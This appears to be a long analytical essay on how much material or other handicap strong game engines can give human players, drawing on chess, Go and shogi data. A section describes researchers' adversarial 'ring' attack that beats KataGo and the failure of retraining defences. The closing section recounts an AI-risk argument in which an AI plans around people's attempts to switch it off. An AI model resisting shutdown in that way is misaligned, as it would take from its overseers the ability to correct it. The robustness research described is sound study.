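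They also disagreed about what Leela's wins look like. Kaufman said some came from simple tactics and others from an accumulation of small errors. When Whittington asked for examples of the second kind, Kaufman had none ready. He conceded that at full queen odds the human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. But counting blunders can mislead. A player may blunder because earlier moves used up nearly all their time, or may blunder a piece, still be winning, and lose the rest of the advantage gradually.

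### Two knights in blitz

The next challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with LeelaPieceOdds playing White without either knight. By textbook values, this handicap is 6 points, the same as queen for knight. Kaufman considers it slightly larger. From odds games, he values pieces in the starting position at 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, with the f-pawn as 1. By these values, two knights are worth 6 and queen for knight is worth only 5.

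LeelaPieceOdds had a net trained for two-knight odds, and its results against people had been almost as good as those at queen for knight. But Drozdowski had just beaten it convincingly in test games at 3'+1", so Kaufman set the time control at 3'+0" and planned to relax it only if several top blitz players failed. This time he didn't accept 2'+1" as a substitute.

The $300 would go to the first player with at least ten wins and an overall plus score, counting every game from the start of the challenge. Wins caused by a crash or a lost connection didn't count. FMs and above could enter with a Lichess blitz rating of at least 2500 over 50 or more games, and Kaufman was willing to make exceptions for strong players without the title or rating. He expected the winner would need a peak FIDE rating above 2700 or a Lichess blitz rating of about 2900. He also expected livelier games than in the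 first challenge, because Leela takes more risks to win when it has a queen.

Leela had looked much more beatable at this handicap in Jerusalem, where it won only one of five classical games against much weaker players.

### Fourteen heavier handicaps

LeelaPieceOdds accepts 14 handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks. When the bot opened in December 2024, the team published a rule for comparing them. They valued a queen at 9, a rook at 4.6, a pair of bishops at 7 and a knight at 3, and estimated that each extra point of material given up lowers Leela's rating by about 70. The table applies this rule, with full queen odds as zero. The last column counts the pieces Leela still has besides its king and pawns.

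| Missing pieces | Points | Predicted rating compared with queen odds | Pieces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two knights | 6.0 | +210 | 5 |
| Two bishops | 7.0 | +140 | 5 |
| Rook and knight | 7.6 | +100 | 5 |
| Two rooks | 9.2 | −15 | 5 |
| Two bishops and knight | 10.0 | −70 | 4 |
| Rook and two knights | 10.6 | −110 | 4 |
| Rook and two bishops | 11.6 | −180 | 4 |
| Queen and knight | 12.0 | −210 | 5 |
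| Two bishops and two knights | 13.0 | −280 | 3 |
| Queen and rook | 13.6 | −320 | 5 |
| Queen and two knights | 15.0 | −420 | 4 |
| Queen and two bishops | 16.0 | −490 | 4 |
| Queen, rook and knight | 16.6 | −530 | 4 |
| Queen and two rooks | 18.2 | −645 | 4 |

If the break-even rating at queen odds is 2000 at some fairly slow time control, the rule predicts that a player rated about 1680 would break even with an extra queen and rook, and one rated about 1355 with an extra queen and two rooks. This is only a rule of thumb. For queen for knight, it predicts a gap of 210 points from full queen odds, but the actual gap was more than 400 according to the same announcement.

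For *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), AI alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen downloaded the bot's Lichess games and sorted them by handicap, time control and the human's rating. He used the human's rating for that time control on the day of the game, grouped ratings into bands of 100 points, and combined the games Leela played as White and as Black. Most of his graphs cover blitz and rapid because there were often too few bullet and classical games to be informative. Many bands contain few games, and in one case a single person with more than a thousand games produced a spike between 1400 and 1499.

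When a reader asked for one break-even rating per handicap, Gillen fitted a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve gives the human's chance of winning at each rating, and he estimated the break-even rating as the point where it crosses 50%. The method works badly at the smallest handicaps because too few strong players had tried them. Gillen had to extrapolate beyond the ratings in the data, and his estimate for two knights in blitz was visibly wrong. He guessed that all his estimates were a couple of hundred points too high and asked people not to share the graph without that warning.

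He had noticed that he won a little more often than the data predicted for his rating, and he suggested two reasons. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested. People also copy Leela's speed, so they play faster, and therefore worse, than they would against a person. A commenter added that people resign earlier than usual, as he had done himself, because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available.

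The first effect depends on players with the same rating having different chances of winning. If everyone in a rating band had the same chance and stopped after their first win, the overall percentage would still be right. But suppose half of them win 50% of their games at some handicap, the other half win 10%, and all of them stop after one win. The first group needs two games on average and the second needs ten. Together they win two games in every twelve, or 17%, although the average player's chance is 30%. One commenter, with a blitz rating around 2470, described doing much the same at queen odds. He lost his first games, slowly worked out how to play, and stopped after about 70 games at 5'+3" when his score passed 50%.

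Other factors could instead make Leela look weaker than it is. Anyone secretly using an engine would improve the human results. A commenter also believed that the developers had trained nets only for knight and queen odds. If so, at most of these handicaps Leela was playing positions unlike those it had learned from, and a net trained for, say, queen and rook odds might do better.

### Why Leela fades when few pieces remain

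Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, had given up on queen odds after several losses. With two extra bishops and two extra knights, he won within nine games and about 40 minutes. He lost or drew the games before that, including one stalemate. From reading about chess, he knew to avoid blunders, keep his pieces defended and trade when ahead.

At that handicap, Leela starts with a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns. By textbook values, the human is ahead by 39 points to 27. After the players trade queens and all the rooks, the human leads 20 to 8, and Leela has only its king and pawns. The trades don't all have to be even. The commenter gave up extra material to force one of them and was still 7 points ahead.

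Each trade also removes possible traps. A rook has at most 14 moves and a king at most 8, so Leela has at most 22 moves if those are its only pieces left. Before moving, a beginner can check that each of these replies is harmless. In a full middlegame Leela has many more moves, and the danger often lies several moves ahead, where a search finds it far better than a person does.

The commenter thought he would probably lose if Leela gave up a queen and knight, or a queen and rook, because Leela would have five pieces for him to trade off, instead of the three it has without its four minor pieces. A queen and knight are worth 12 textbook points, the same as four minor pieces. As an invented example, suppose a beginner gets through each trade without a serious mistake 80% of the time. He would get through three trades 51% of the time and five trades 33% of the time.

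Gillen agreed that the game is usually over when Leela is down to a couple of pieces. But he had to learn not to get lazy at that stage, because Leela forced a stalemate a couple of times.

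## What decides how much material skill can overcome?

No engine can save a lost position against perfect play. Leela wins games it starts from lost positions because people make mistakes, so the material it can give away depends on how often its opponents make mistakes and how many they can make before losing the advantage.

### The ceiling

Suppose a game lasts 60 moves, and on each move the odds-receiver has the same small chance *e* of making a serious mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is

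1 − (1 − e)^60

If one serious mistake is enough to lose the whole advantage, the odds-giver's score can't exceed the share of games in which the human makes one, however well the odds-giver plays. With a bigger handicap, the human might have to make three serious mistakes to lose the advantage, which lowers the limit.

| Chance of a serious mistake per move | At least one in 60 moves | At least three in 60 moves |
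|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 58% |
| 1% | 45% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 6% | less than 0.01% |

The numbers are only illustrative, because real mistakes vary in size and tend to cluster, but they show why extra material protects a careful player much better than a careless one. At a 1% error rate, the bigger handicap reduces the engine's best possible score from 45% to 2%. At a 5% error rate, its best possible score is still above 50% with the bigger handicap.

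An engine can raise these limits by prolonging the game. A player who makes a serious mistake on 1% of moves has a 63% chance of making at least one over 100 moves. The engine can also make the position harder. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examines people's blunders in positions with at most six pieces, where computers have worked out the exact result. Higher-rated players blundered less often, but the difficulty of the position, measured by the share of possible moves that are blunders, mattered more. When that share was 0.2 higher, the blunder rate rose by more than it would with a 600-point drop in rating. The figure may differ for a full board, but it suggests that an engine can gain as much by complicating the game as it would by facing a far weaker opponent.

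Complications can also backfire. M Ansari noticed that the queen-odds bot often plays moves that allow a forced mate, even in the middlegame. Kaufman replied that the usual cause is search contempt's low node limit at queen odds. A player who sees more than this limit allows for can win.

### Thinking time

More time lowers a person's error rate, but Leela takes only a second or two per move anyway. Even two extra seconds per move have a visible effect. In May 2025 Kaufman counted the queen-odds bot's games with White since the start of April. In three-minute games with no increment, it had won 27, drawn 7 and lost 19 against players with Lichess blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800. With a two-second increment, it did not come out ahead against that group, but it did against players rated 2400 to 2600, with 328 wins, 59 draws and 141 losses.

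If the two groups averaged 2700 and 2500, Leela performed at about 2750 without the increment and 2630 with it. The two-second increment therefore lowered its performance by about 120 points. That difference could easily be 50 points larger or smaller, because the 2750 figure comes from only 53 games and the 2630 figure is well below the 2767 in Kaufman's own survey for roughly the same period.

The widest comparison is at rook odds, where Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters and at 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. Kaufman, writing for Leela Chess Zero, rounds the difference to 600 points. The usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better at 90'+30" than at 3'+2", so he suggests that odds games widen the gap.

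But the two ratings come from games against different people, and Leela's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of its opponents. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417, which reduces the gap to 492. Many of the Jerusalem players were probably underrated, which would reduce the gap further. They may also have been more motivated, because they could win prize money while the grandmasters were playing casual games. On the other hand, Leela improved over the ten months of blitz games, and the Jerusalem games came near the end, so the gap might be larger for a single version of Leela.

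Allowing for chance, the gap could be anywhere from about 450 to 690 points. That range includes the ordinary 500, so the results don't show that odds make time more valuable.

Joel Benjamin's games are better evidence on that question because they show the same person at two time controls. He performed about 415 rating points better against the knight-odds bot with an hour than he had in practice games with 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. That is a large gain for a move from rapid to classical, but the match had only eight games and he may have taken the practice less seriously.

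Extra time is less help to the player who is ahead when the opponent gets it too. *How Lost is a Losing Position?*, a post on Lichess, compares Stockfish's evaluations with the results of 1,000 human games at each of eight time controls, from 1'+0" to 10'+5". Players lost winning positions most often in bullet, and from blitz upwards extra time made little difference. This is probably because the player who is behind also defends better with more time, whereas Leela gains nothing from its opponent's longer clock.

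### The defender's skill

Giving up a knight is a much bigger handicap against a strong player than against a weak one. In 2008 Kaufman, then rated about 2400, estimated how large a rating gap the knight makes up for. He had played many knight-odds games with students. titotal's blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes his estimates.

| Player with the extra knight | Rating gap the knight makes up for |
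|---|---|
| Average eight-year-old | About 50 |
| Rated 900 | 200 |
| Rated 1100 | 300 |
| Rated 1400 | 400 |
| Rated 1800 | 600 |
| IM level | About 1,000 |

Kaufman's 2024 estimates for rapid games, on the Chess.com scale, are lower but also rise with the player's rating, from about 350 points at 1600 to 440 at 1800 and 570 at 2000.

His explanation is that weaker players are more likely to blunder a piece or more. If both players lose several pieces by accident, it hardly matters who started with an extra knight. To put this in numbers, suppose that mistakes by both players shift the material balance by a random amount over the game, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s* pawns. The chance that the player with the extra knight finishes ahead is then

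Φ(3/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 3 is the value of the knight. If *s* is 20, as it might be among small children, the chance is 56%, which is worth about 40 rating points. If *s* is 3, it is 84%, or 290 points. If *s* is 1, it is 99.9%, or about 1,150 points. The values of *s* are invented, but the same knight covers nearly the whole range of Kaufman's table just because the players make fewer mistakes.

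Ordinary games show the same effect. *How Lost is a Losing Position?* reports that in a league played at 45'+45", players who were a knight behind by Stockfish's evaluation scored about 25%, and those roughly a rook behind scored 20%. A score of 25% corresponds to a rating gap of only 190 points. The data scientist Chris Goldammer had earlier found that a player a knight down scores at least 50% against an opponent rated 400 points lower. Kaufman gives the same 400-point figure for a player rated 1400.

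The Lichess post also compares three-minute games without increment at different rating levels. When one side was a pawn behind, beginners and masters scored about the same. When the gap was about three pawns or more, stronger players were clearly better at winning with the advantage.

An experiment with engines produced nearly the opposite of Kaufman's pattern. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish play against itself at 20 search depths, both with all its pieces and with 20 different combinations missing. Every version played every other version 18 times. A missing piece lowered the ratings of the versions with the shallowest search the most, those with the deepest search less, and those in between the least.

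The weakest version in Hintze's experiment played at an estimated 1614, so the experiment didn't test beginner-level play. The original ratings ranged from about −2500 to 5000, and Hintze used a fitted curve to convert them to a realistic scale. How many rating points a piece is worth at either end therefore depends partly on that curve. Hintze also acknowledges that no engine plays like a human. Kaufman's pattern has better support for games involving people.

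Weaker players need far more material to beat Leela, because they have a much larger rating gap to close and an extra piece makes up for fewer rating points at their level. In the forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds*, Kaufman estimated that players rated below 1500 may need an extra queen and two rooks to win, depending on the time control.

### Which piece is missing

Kaufman's piece values for odds games differ most from the textbook values when the missing piece is a rook. The table compares Kaufman's values with two other modern sets listed in *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026).

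| Piece | Textbook | AlphaZero (2020) | Kaufman, middlegame (2022) | Kaufman, missing from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 | 5 | 4 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 8 |

Values in the last column are in f-pawns and those in the other columns are in average pawns, so it is safer to compare ratios. A rook is worth 1.5 to 1.8 knights in the first three columns but only 1.3 in the last. Kaufman gives the rook its usual value of 5 in the middlegame. He lowers it to 4, "perhaps slightly more", only for a rook that is missing from the start of the game.

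A piece's value depends on what it can do in a given position. Tang and colleagues define that value as the engine's evaluation of the position minus its evaluation of the same position without the piece, and they trained a neural network to predict it. The network values a bishop on g7 at about 4.5 pawns in one position because White's pawns block its path, and at 9.5 in another, where the bishop is part of an attack.

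The a-rook starts in a corner behind its own pawn. A knight can move immediately, and one pawn move lets out a bishop or the queen, but a rook usually needs an open column, which appears only after the players have traded pawns. titotal, who had an extra rook against Stockfish, explains that the opening is therefore effectively an even game. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the advantage. ArnieChipmunk, a strong Dutch amateur, describes the same problem against Leela in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*. The extra rook was "typically entirely useless", while Leela's only rook supported its attacks.

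A missing bishop is a slightly bigger handicap than a missing knight, probably because it breaks up the bishop pair. In an older study, Kaufman found that having both bishops was worth about half a pawn, whatever else was on the board. He quotes a grandmaster who says that, apart from that bonus, a knight is worth more than a bishop in the opening.

Hintze's experiment supports the lower value for the rook. Stockfish did worse without a bishop and a pawn than without a rook, which Hintze couldn't explain with any existing set of piece values. In textbooks, a bishop and a pawn are together worth 4 and a rook 5, but by Kaufman's values for the starting position, the bishop and pawn are worth 4.5 and the rook about 4, so one would expect Stockfish to do worse without the bishop and pawn.

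The difference between rook odds and queen odds is much larger. In spring 2025 the grandmaster Andrew Tang, a bullet specialist, played Leela at one minute a game. He lost all 21 games at rook odds. When Leela gave him a queen, he lost the first three games but later won a short session 2½–1½.

Training also affects how large a handicap appears. The nets for knight and rook odds were trained against the same grandmaster-level opponent, so Leela rates its chances lower without a rook and accepts draws more readily. Kaufman says drawing with Leela is much easier at rook odds, though winning is still very hard. People's better results at rook odds than at knight odds may therefore come partly from Leela's low evaluation of its chances. Training the rook net against a weaker opponent might correct this.

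Kaufman values a queen at 8 in the starting position, the same as two rooks together, but Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks. As of December 2025, Leela had no net trained to play without both rooks, and Kaufman thought such a net might change the result.

### How people learn to beat the bots

ArnieChipmunk, a candidate master (the FIDE title below FM), needed almost 100 games to beat Leela at rook odds. At knight odds, ArnieChipmunk first won with White after about 150 attempts and with Black after nearly 1,000 games in total, and scored barely 1% overall. That score is a poor measure of playing strength, because ArnieChipmunk resigned most of the games within a few moves when the opening wasn't the right one.

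ArnieChipmunk's win with Black came from repeating a single endgame. In one line of the Center Game (1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Qxd4), an opening ArnieChipmunk had written a book about, Black could return the extra piece for a pawn and still have a winning position. ArnieChipmunk lost the first few attempts, but Leela followed the same plan each time, and according to Stockfish it wasn't the best defence. ArnieChipmunk therefore only had to find one better move per game until the endgame was won.

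*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes ArnieChipmunk's next project, which was to beat Leela when it played without its b1 knight. ArnieChipmunk chose the Philidor Countergambit (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5), an opening he knew well. It has a terrible reputation when White has all its pieces, but he thought that without the b1 knight, Black's central pawns might support a counterattack. Leela went into a line for which Morphy had once invented a rook sacrifice. The first few attempts failed. In the game ArnieChipmunk eventually won, he reached a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn in their way) and still needed dozens of moves to win it.

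Prepared openings work against Leela at knight odds because it still plays fairly normal openings. At queen and rook odds it plays much stranger ones, so opponents can prepare less. Even at knight odds, ArnieChipmunk had to wait for Leela to play the right line. Playing many games isn't enough by itself. By April 2025 the grandmaster David Paravyan had won only five of several hundred games at knight odds.

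The human can also force trades, even unfavorable ones. M Ansari recommends trading a bishop for a knight early on and offering a rook for a bishop, though Leela usually declines. At queen odds, the human can even let Leela trap the queen if the remaining position is a simple win. These would be poor decisions in an ordinary game, but with a large enough lead, it is worth giving up some material to remove the pieces that Leela needs for its tricks.

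Players disagree about whether to aim for closed positions. ArnieChipmunk and Hikaru Nakamura both wanted to avoid them, and ArnieChipmunk sometimes resigned closed positions that were still objectively winning. Pablo Restrepo builds them on purpose because he is often content with a draw. A player who wants to win eventually has to open the position, and by then Leela's pieces are usually better placed.

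Restrepo's results have improved with practice. His rating on the queen-odds leaderboard rose from 2550 at the end of March 2025 to 2673 on 3 May, by which time he had played 3,077 games. Benjamin was first with 2956.

### Fair matches in classical chess

After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated the FIDE rating a person would need to score 50% in a classical match. The table's first row gives his estimates at 90'+30", and the other rows apply his adjustments.

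| Conditions | Rook odds | Knight odds |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, 90'+30" | 2400 | 2600 |
| Fast classical, 45'+30" | 2500 | 2700 |
| Fischer Random, 90'+30" | 2500 | 2700 |

He adds 100 points for Fischer Random, where memorised openings are useless. He doesn't say whether a fast Fischer Random match would add 200.

The rook estimate is close to Leela's performance rating of 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, though that comes from only 17 games. The knight estimate of 2600 has less direct support. Leela's performance rating in its narrow loss to Benjamin in January 2025 was about 2430 at 60'+30". Search contempt, introduced a month later, added about 150 points against people online, which would bring the figure to 2580. Benjamin would presumably have done somewhat better with 90 minutes, but Kaufman considered him a tougher opponent than his rating suggests. The estimate is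 therefore plausible, but it depends on the 150-point gain, which the team measured mostly in fast games.

It is tempting to work out how many rating points a rook costs the engine. Tang and colleagues give a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18. If Leela is about as strong with all its pieces, the calculation is:

- Blitz: 3692 − 2909 = 783 points
- Classical: 3692 − 2321 = 1,371 points

The two answers differ by almost 600 points, although the engine and the missing rook are the same. One reason is that people play better in classical games but keep the same FIDE rating, so Leela's performance rating drops even though its play hasn't changed. Another is that engines earn ratings like 3692 mainly by playing each other, and nobody has reliably tied that scale to FIDE's. Games against people can't link the two scales, because an engine with all its pieces would win practically every one. The odds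 bots also use special nets and a limited search, so they differ from standard Leela by more than the missing rook.

Comparing the same person at two handicaps avoids most of these problems. In Nakamura's blitz matches, the difference between knight odds and rook odds was about 150 rating points after correcting for the first move. Measuring the full value of a rook would require opponents strong enough to score against the engine without odds.

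### How much room is left

Nobody knows how close Leela is to the limit of how much material skill can overcome. In March 2025 Kaufman recalled that ten years earlier, Komodo and ordinary grandmasters were about even in blitz at knight odds. By late 2025 Leela was scoring 75% at rook odds against much stronger grandmasters. People's error rates probably changed little over that decade, so the older engines must have been well below the limit.

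In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Jeremy Gillen expects only moderate further improvement. He suggests that Leela could search more and use a player's past games to predict their mistakes.

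## Do other games and other handicaps show the same?

All the results so far come from chess, and in nearly all of them the engine plays the whole game without a piece. In other games the weaker side gets a different kind of help, such as a head start on the board. A program can also give up thinking time instead of material.

### Handicap stones in Go

Handicaps have long been a normal part of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 intersections. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by surrounding it completely. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so in an even game White gets compensation, called komi, of usually 6½ or 7½ points.

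In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones on the board. Amateur ranks are traditionally one stone apart, so a player three ranks weaker takes three stones. The 羊城晚报 newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of two stones at about 17 points. That is less than 5% of the board, but a lead of that size nearly always decides a game between equal players.

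Most professionals couldn't hold that lead against FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent. After an upgrade in January 2018, it gave two stones to professionals in 34 games and won 30, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. By the Elo formula, that score puts FineArt about 350 points above its opponents even after the handicap. One of them was Ke Jie, among the best players in the world, who lost in 77 moves, when a full game usually takes more than 200.

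People sometimes won. In November 2018 the professional Li Qincheng beat FineArt with two stones. A contributor to the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) noticed that Li still seemed to be giving 7½ points of komi, in which case his head start was closer to 10 points than 17. Lee Sedol, who had lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, won one two-stone game and lost another against the South Korean program HanDol in December 2019.

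### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The best-documented match took place in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones in each of three games against KataGo, a free program and one of the strongest. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and wasn't allowed to calculate during Shin's turns.

Few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the match, and many thought one win would be a success, according to 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on South Korean press reports. KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. Shin resigned the first game (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*), which seemed to confirm the low expectations. He then won the other two, the last by 11½ points (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

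| Game | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 19 July | 299 | Shin won by 4½ points |
| 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11½ points |

Go is scored in points, so we can estimate how much of the head start KataGo recovered. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) gives Shin's lead at the start of the third game as 18½ points, with a 99% chance of winning. If two stones are worth 17 to 18½ points, KataGo gained 12½ to 14 points in the second game and 5½ to 7 in the third. Shin made about 149 moves in the second game and 110 in the third, so he lost less than a tenth of a point per move on average. If he had lost around 0.12 points per move in the second game, KataGo would have won it.

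These figures are only net. A player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety, and a program that is behind may lose points by taking risks. But the figures still show a difference from chess, where a player can give back a whole knight in one move. In Go, a lead can also disappear through many small losses. Go games are also longer, which gives the stronger side more chances to catch up.

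Shin protected his lead in much the same way as David Navara had against Leela. In the second game he chose an opening with a very long standard sequence of moves. 羊城晚报 explains that this settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Trading pieces has the same effect in chess. Shin also mostly avoided fights. When a program starts a fight, or leaves one of its own weak groups undefended, the human has to assume that it has already calculated what follows. Even so, Shin said afterwards that at one point in the middle of the second game he thought he was losing.

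The third game was quieter. Shin secured territory, attacked at move 80 and turned the area he had gained into a safe lead. He then kept recounting the score until the end.

Shin probably benefited from having more time than KataGo. At 20 seconds a move, KataGo can't have used more than about 50 minutes of the second game, which lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo's main developer estimated in 2023 that the best professionals would need about two stones at tournament speeds, and thought that faster games would favour the program. Shin's 2–1 win fits that estimate, though three games are too few to establish it. FineArt's much better score fits the pattern in chess if those online games were fast, but FineArt is a different program and played many different opponents.

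### How KataGo prepares for weaker opponents

KataGo learns by playing against itself, and some of these games start with handicap stones. In others, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides receive the ratio as an input. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where a shorter search leads to mistakes, and the other side learns to keep the position simple.

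A user can then set KataGo to assume the same kind of advantage over a real opponent. The setting counts doublings of search, so a value of 3 means eight times as much search as the opponent. Leela's contempt setting is similar but uses a rating gap.

The same net plays both sides in training. If the stronger side finds a trick that works too well, the weaker side soon learns to avoid it, so the stronger side should be left with general methods for playing against someone who sees less. But people don't make the same mistakes as a version of KataGo with less search. The developer thought this training had a fairly minor effect and that KataGo played too "honestly" in handicap games. At handicaps of more than six stones, strong humans were probably better than KataGo at beating much weaker players, even though they were weaker than KataGo in normal games.

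The developer suggested that a better handicap program could start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online. Leela's trainers did the equivalent in chess, and the results at knight odds improved by about 400 rating points. Shin's win is therefore weak evidence about the largest handicap a Go program could give. KataGo may be closer to Komodo Dragon, an excellent player with limited preparation for handicaps, than to the current Leela bots.

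As in chess, there is a limit to the handicap that even a perfect program could give Shin, and it would depend on how many points he loses through his own mistakes.

### Shogi: captured pieces come back

Shogi, or Japanese chess, is closer to chess, but a player who captures a piece keeps it and can later use a turn to put it back on the board as their own. To give a handicap, the stronger player removes some of their pieces before the game, and neither side can use them.

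A missing piece matters less in shogi than in chess, partly because trades don't remove pieces from the game. In chess, four even trades turn a deficit of 9 pieces to 8 into a worse one of 5 to 4. In shogi, players can put the pieces they capture back on the board as their own, so the same trades leave the material at 9 to 8 and the stronger player still has many pieces to use.

Captures also count for more in shogi, because the player who captures a piece can use it. If a chess player is 4 points behind and wins a piece worth 2, the deficit falls to 2. In shogi the same capture levels the game, ignoring small differences in value between a piece on the board and one in hand, because the opponent loses 2 points and the player gains 2. The rule applies to both sides, but it lets a stronger player who starts behind catch up with fewer captures.

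Shogi handicaps are correspondingly large. On the Japan Shogi Association's scale for amateurs, the stronger player gives up their only rook when the players are four ranks apart. At six or seven ranks, they give up both the rook and their only bishop, the two strongest pieces. At ten ranks or more, they also give up both lances and both knights, leaving 14 of their 20 pieces. By one estimate, this six-piece handicap is about as large as queen odds in chess or nine stones in Go.

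Some shogi players use a newer handicap in which the stronger player gives the missing pieces to the opponent instead of removing them from the game. This is a much larger handicap than removing the same pieces. The value of a resource therefore depends on the rules for using it and the players' skill. These comparisons come mostly from human teaching practice, so they are weak evidence of how large a handicap a shogi engine could give a professional.

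### Less time and less computing power

Having less thinking time differs from having less material because the engine still starts from an equal position. If it plays well enough, it can draw without relying on its opponent's mistakes.

In the best-known test, which DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, then a leading traditional engine. With equal time, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, which is a score of about 57%, or a rating gap of only 50 points. Yet it also came out ahead in further games with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

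A small advantage in skill made up for a large disadvantage in time, but it would not have come close to making up for a missing knight between engines of that strength. Extra time probably helps an engine less when it already finds most of the good moves.

AlphaZero also examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It used far more computation on each position, though, because it evaluated them with a large neural net, running on specialised chips. It therefore didn't get by with a thousandth of Stockfish's computing power, as is sometimes claimed, so the match was a clean test of time odds but not of hardware odds.

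Newer programs have long since overtaken both engines. In the recent Shin match, a program played with less time than its opponent, but the match also used two handicap stones. All three games had the same limits, so the results don't show how much each handicap mattered.

### The weak program that beat KataGo

In the examples so far, the stronger player had a handicap. In 2022, a group of researchers instead looked for a way for a weak Go program to beat KataGo on equal terms.

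*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an attacking program by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its defeats. The attacker only had to find whatever made this particular opponent lose, so it didn't have to learn to play Go well.

In the most successful attack, the attacker builds a group that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop around it. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo's net treats the loop as safe until it can no longer be saved, and the attacker captures all of it. A person who knows what to look for can see the danger many moves earlier.

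The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), although amateurs easily beat the attacker. The Elo formula can't describe these results, because a 97% score would put the attacker about 600 points above KataGo and the amateurs higher still, when KataGo is far stronger than any amateur. A rating predicts results well when players make roughly the same kinds of mistakes, but it can fail to reflect a weakness that ordinary opponents never test.

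The researchers' improved attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. KataGo's search uses the net to evaluate positions, so if the net misjudges the ring, searching more positions may not reveal the threat in time.

The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman Go programs. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games. Pelrine was a strong amateur, well below the professionals to whom such programs can give a two-stone handicap.

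Shin won by playing excellent Go to keep the advantage he started with, while Pelrine started level and exploited a specific fault in his opponent. Pelrine's method is closer to ArnieChipmunk's win against Leela, which also depended on an opponent that kept making the same mistake. Unlike ArnieChipmunk, Pelrine didn't have to find the fault himself, because a program had already found it over many games.

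KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. This helped KataGo against those attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack still worked. It used a larger, more elongated ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which searched 65,536 positions per move. The original attack had won more often against KataGo without this training, so the training had made the weakness harder to exploit.

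The researchers also tried several rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. These defences stopped some known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

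## Did an amateur's wins over Stockfish at queen odds settle the question for AI risk?

Odds chess entered the debate on AI risk in June 2023, more than a year before the Leela team had a net trained for it. The blogger titotal used odds chess to answer Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can act in any domain, to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He thought working out the details of such a fight was pointless because "you just cannot expect to win ...".

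The comparison is appealing because it explains how someone can be sure of a result without knowing how it will come about. An amateur can't predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), Miles used Go instead, saying he was guaranteed to lose to AlphaGo but would lose only a game, because the program deals only with the Go board. An AI that acts in the real world could plan for people's attempts to switch it off or change its goals, much as AlphaGo plans for its opponent's moves.

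Both comparisons assume that the two sides start level. titotal wanted to know what happens when they don't.

### About 65 games against Stockfish

As a child, titotal played at queen odds against a father good enough to play blindfolded, and still often lost. By 2023 titotal had Lichess ratings of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid, which an online calculator converted to about 1100 on the FIDE scale. Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549. For a gap that large, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about one chance in 1.3 million on equal terms. In practice, titotal thought the chance was probably closer to that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

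| Handicap | Games | Win rate | titotal's estimated rating with the extra material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | About 50, with one draw and one win | 2% | 2750 |
| Two bishops | Two wins and two losses described | 50% | 3549 |
| Queen | 10, with one loss | 90% | 3900 |

titotal also tried a few games at knight odds and lost them all.

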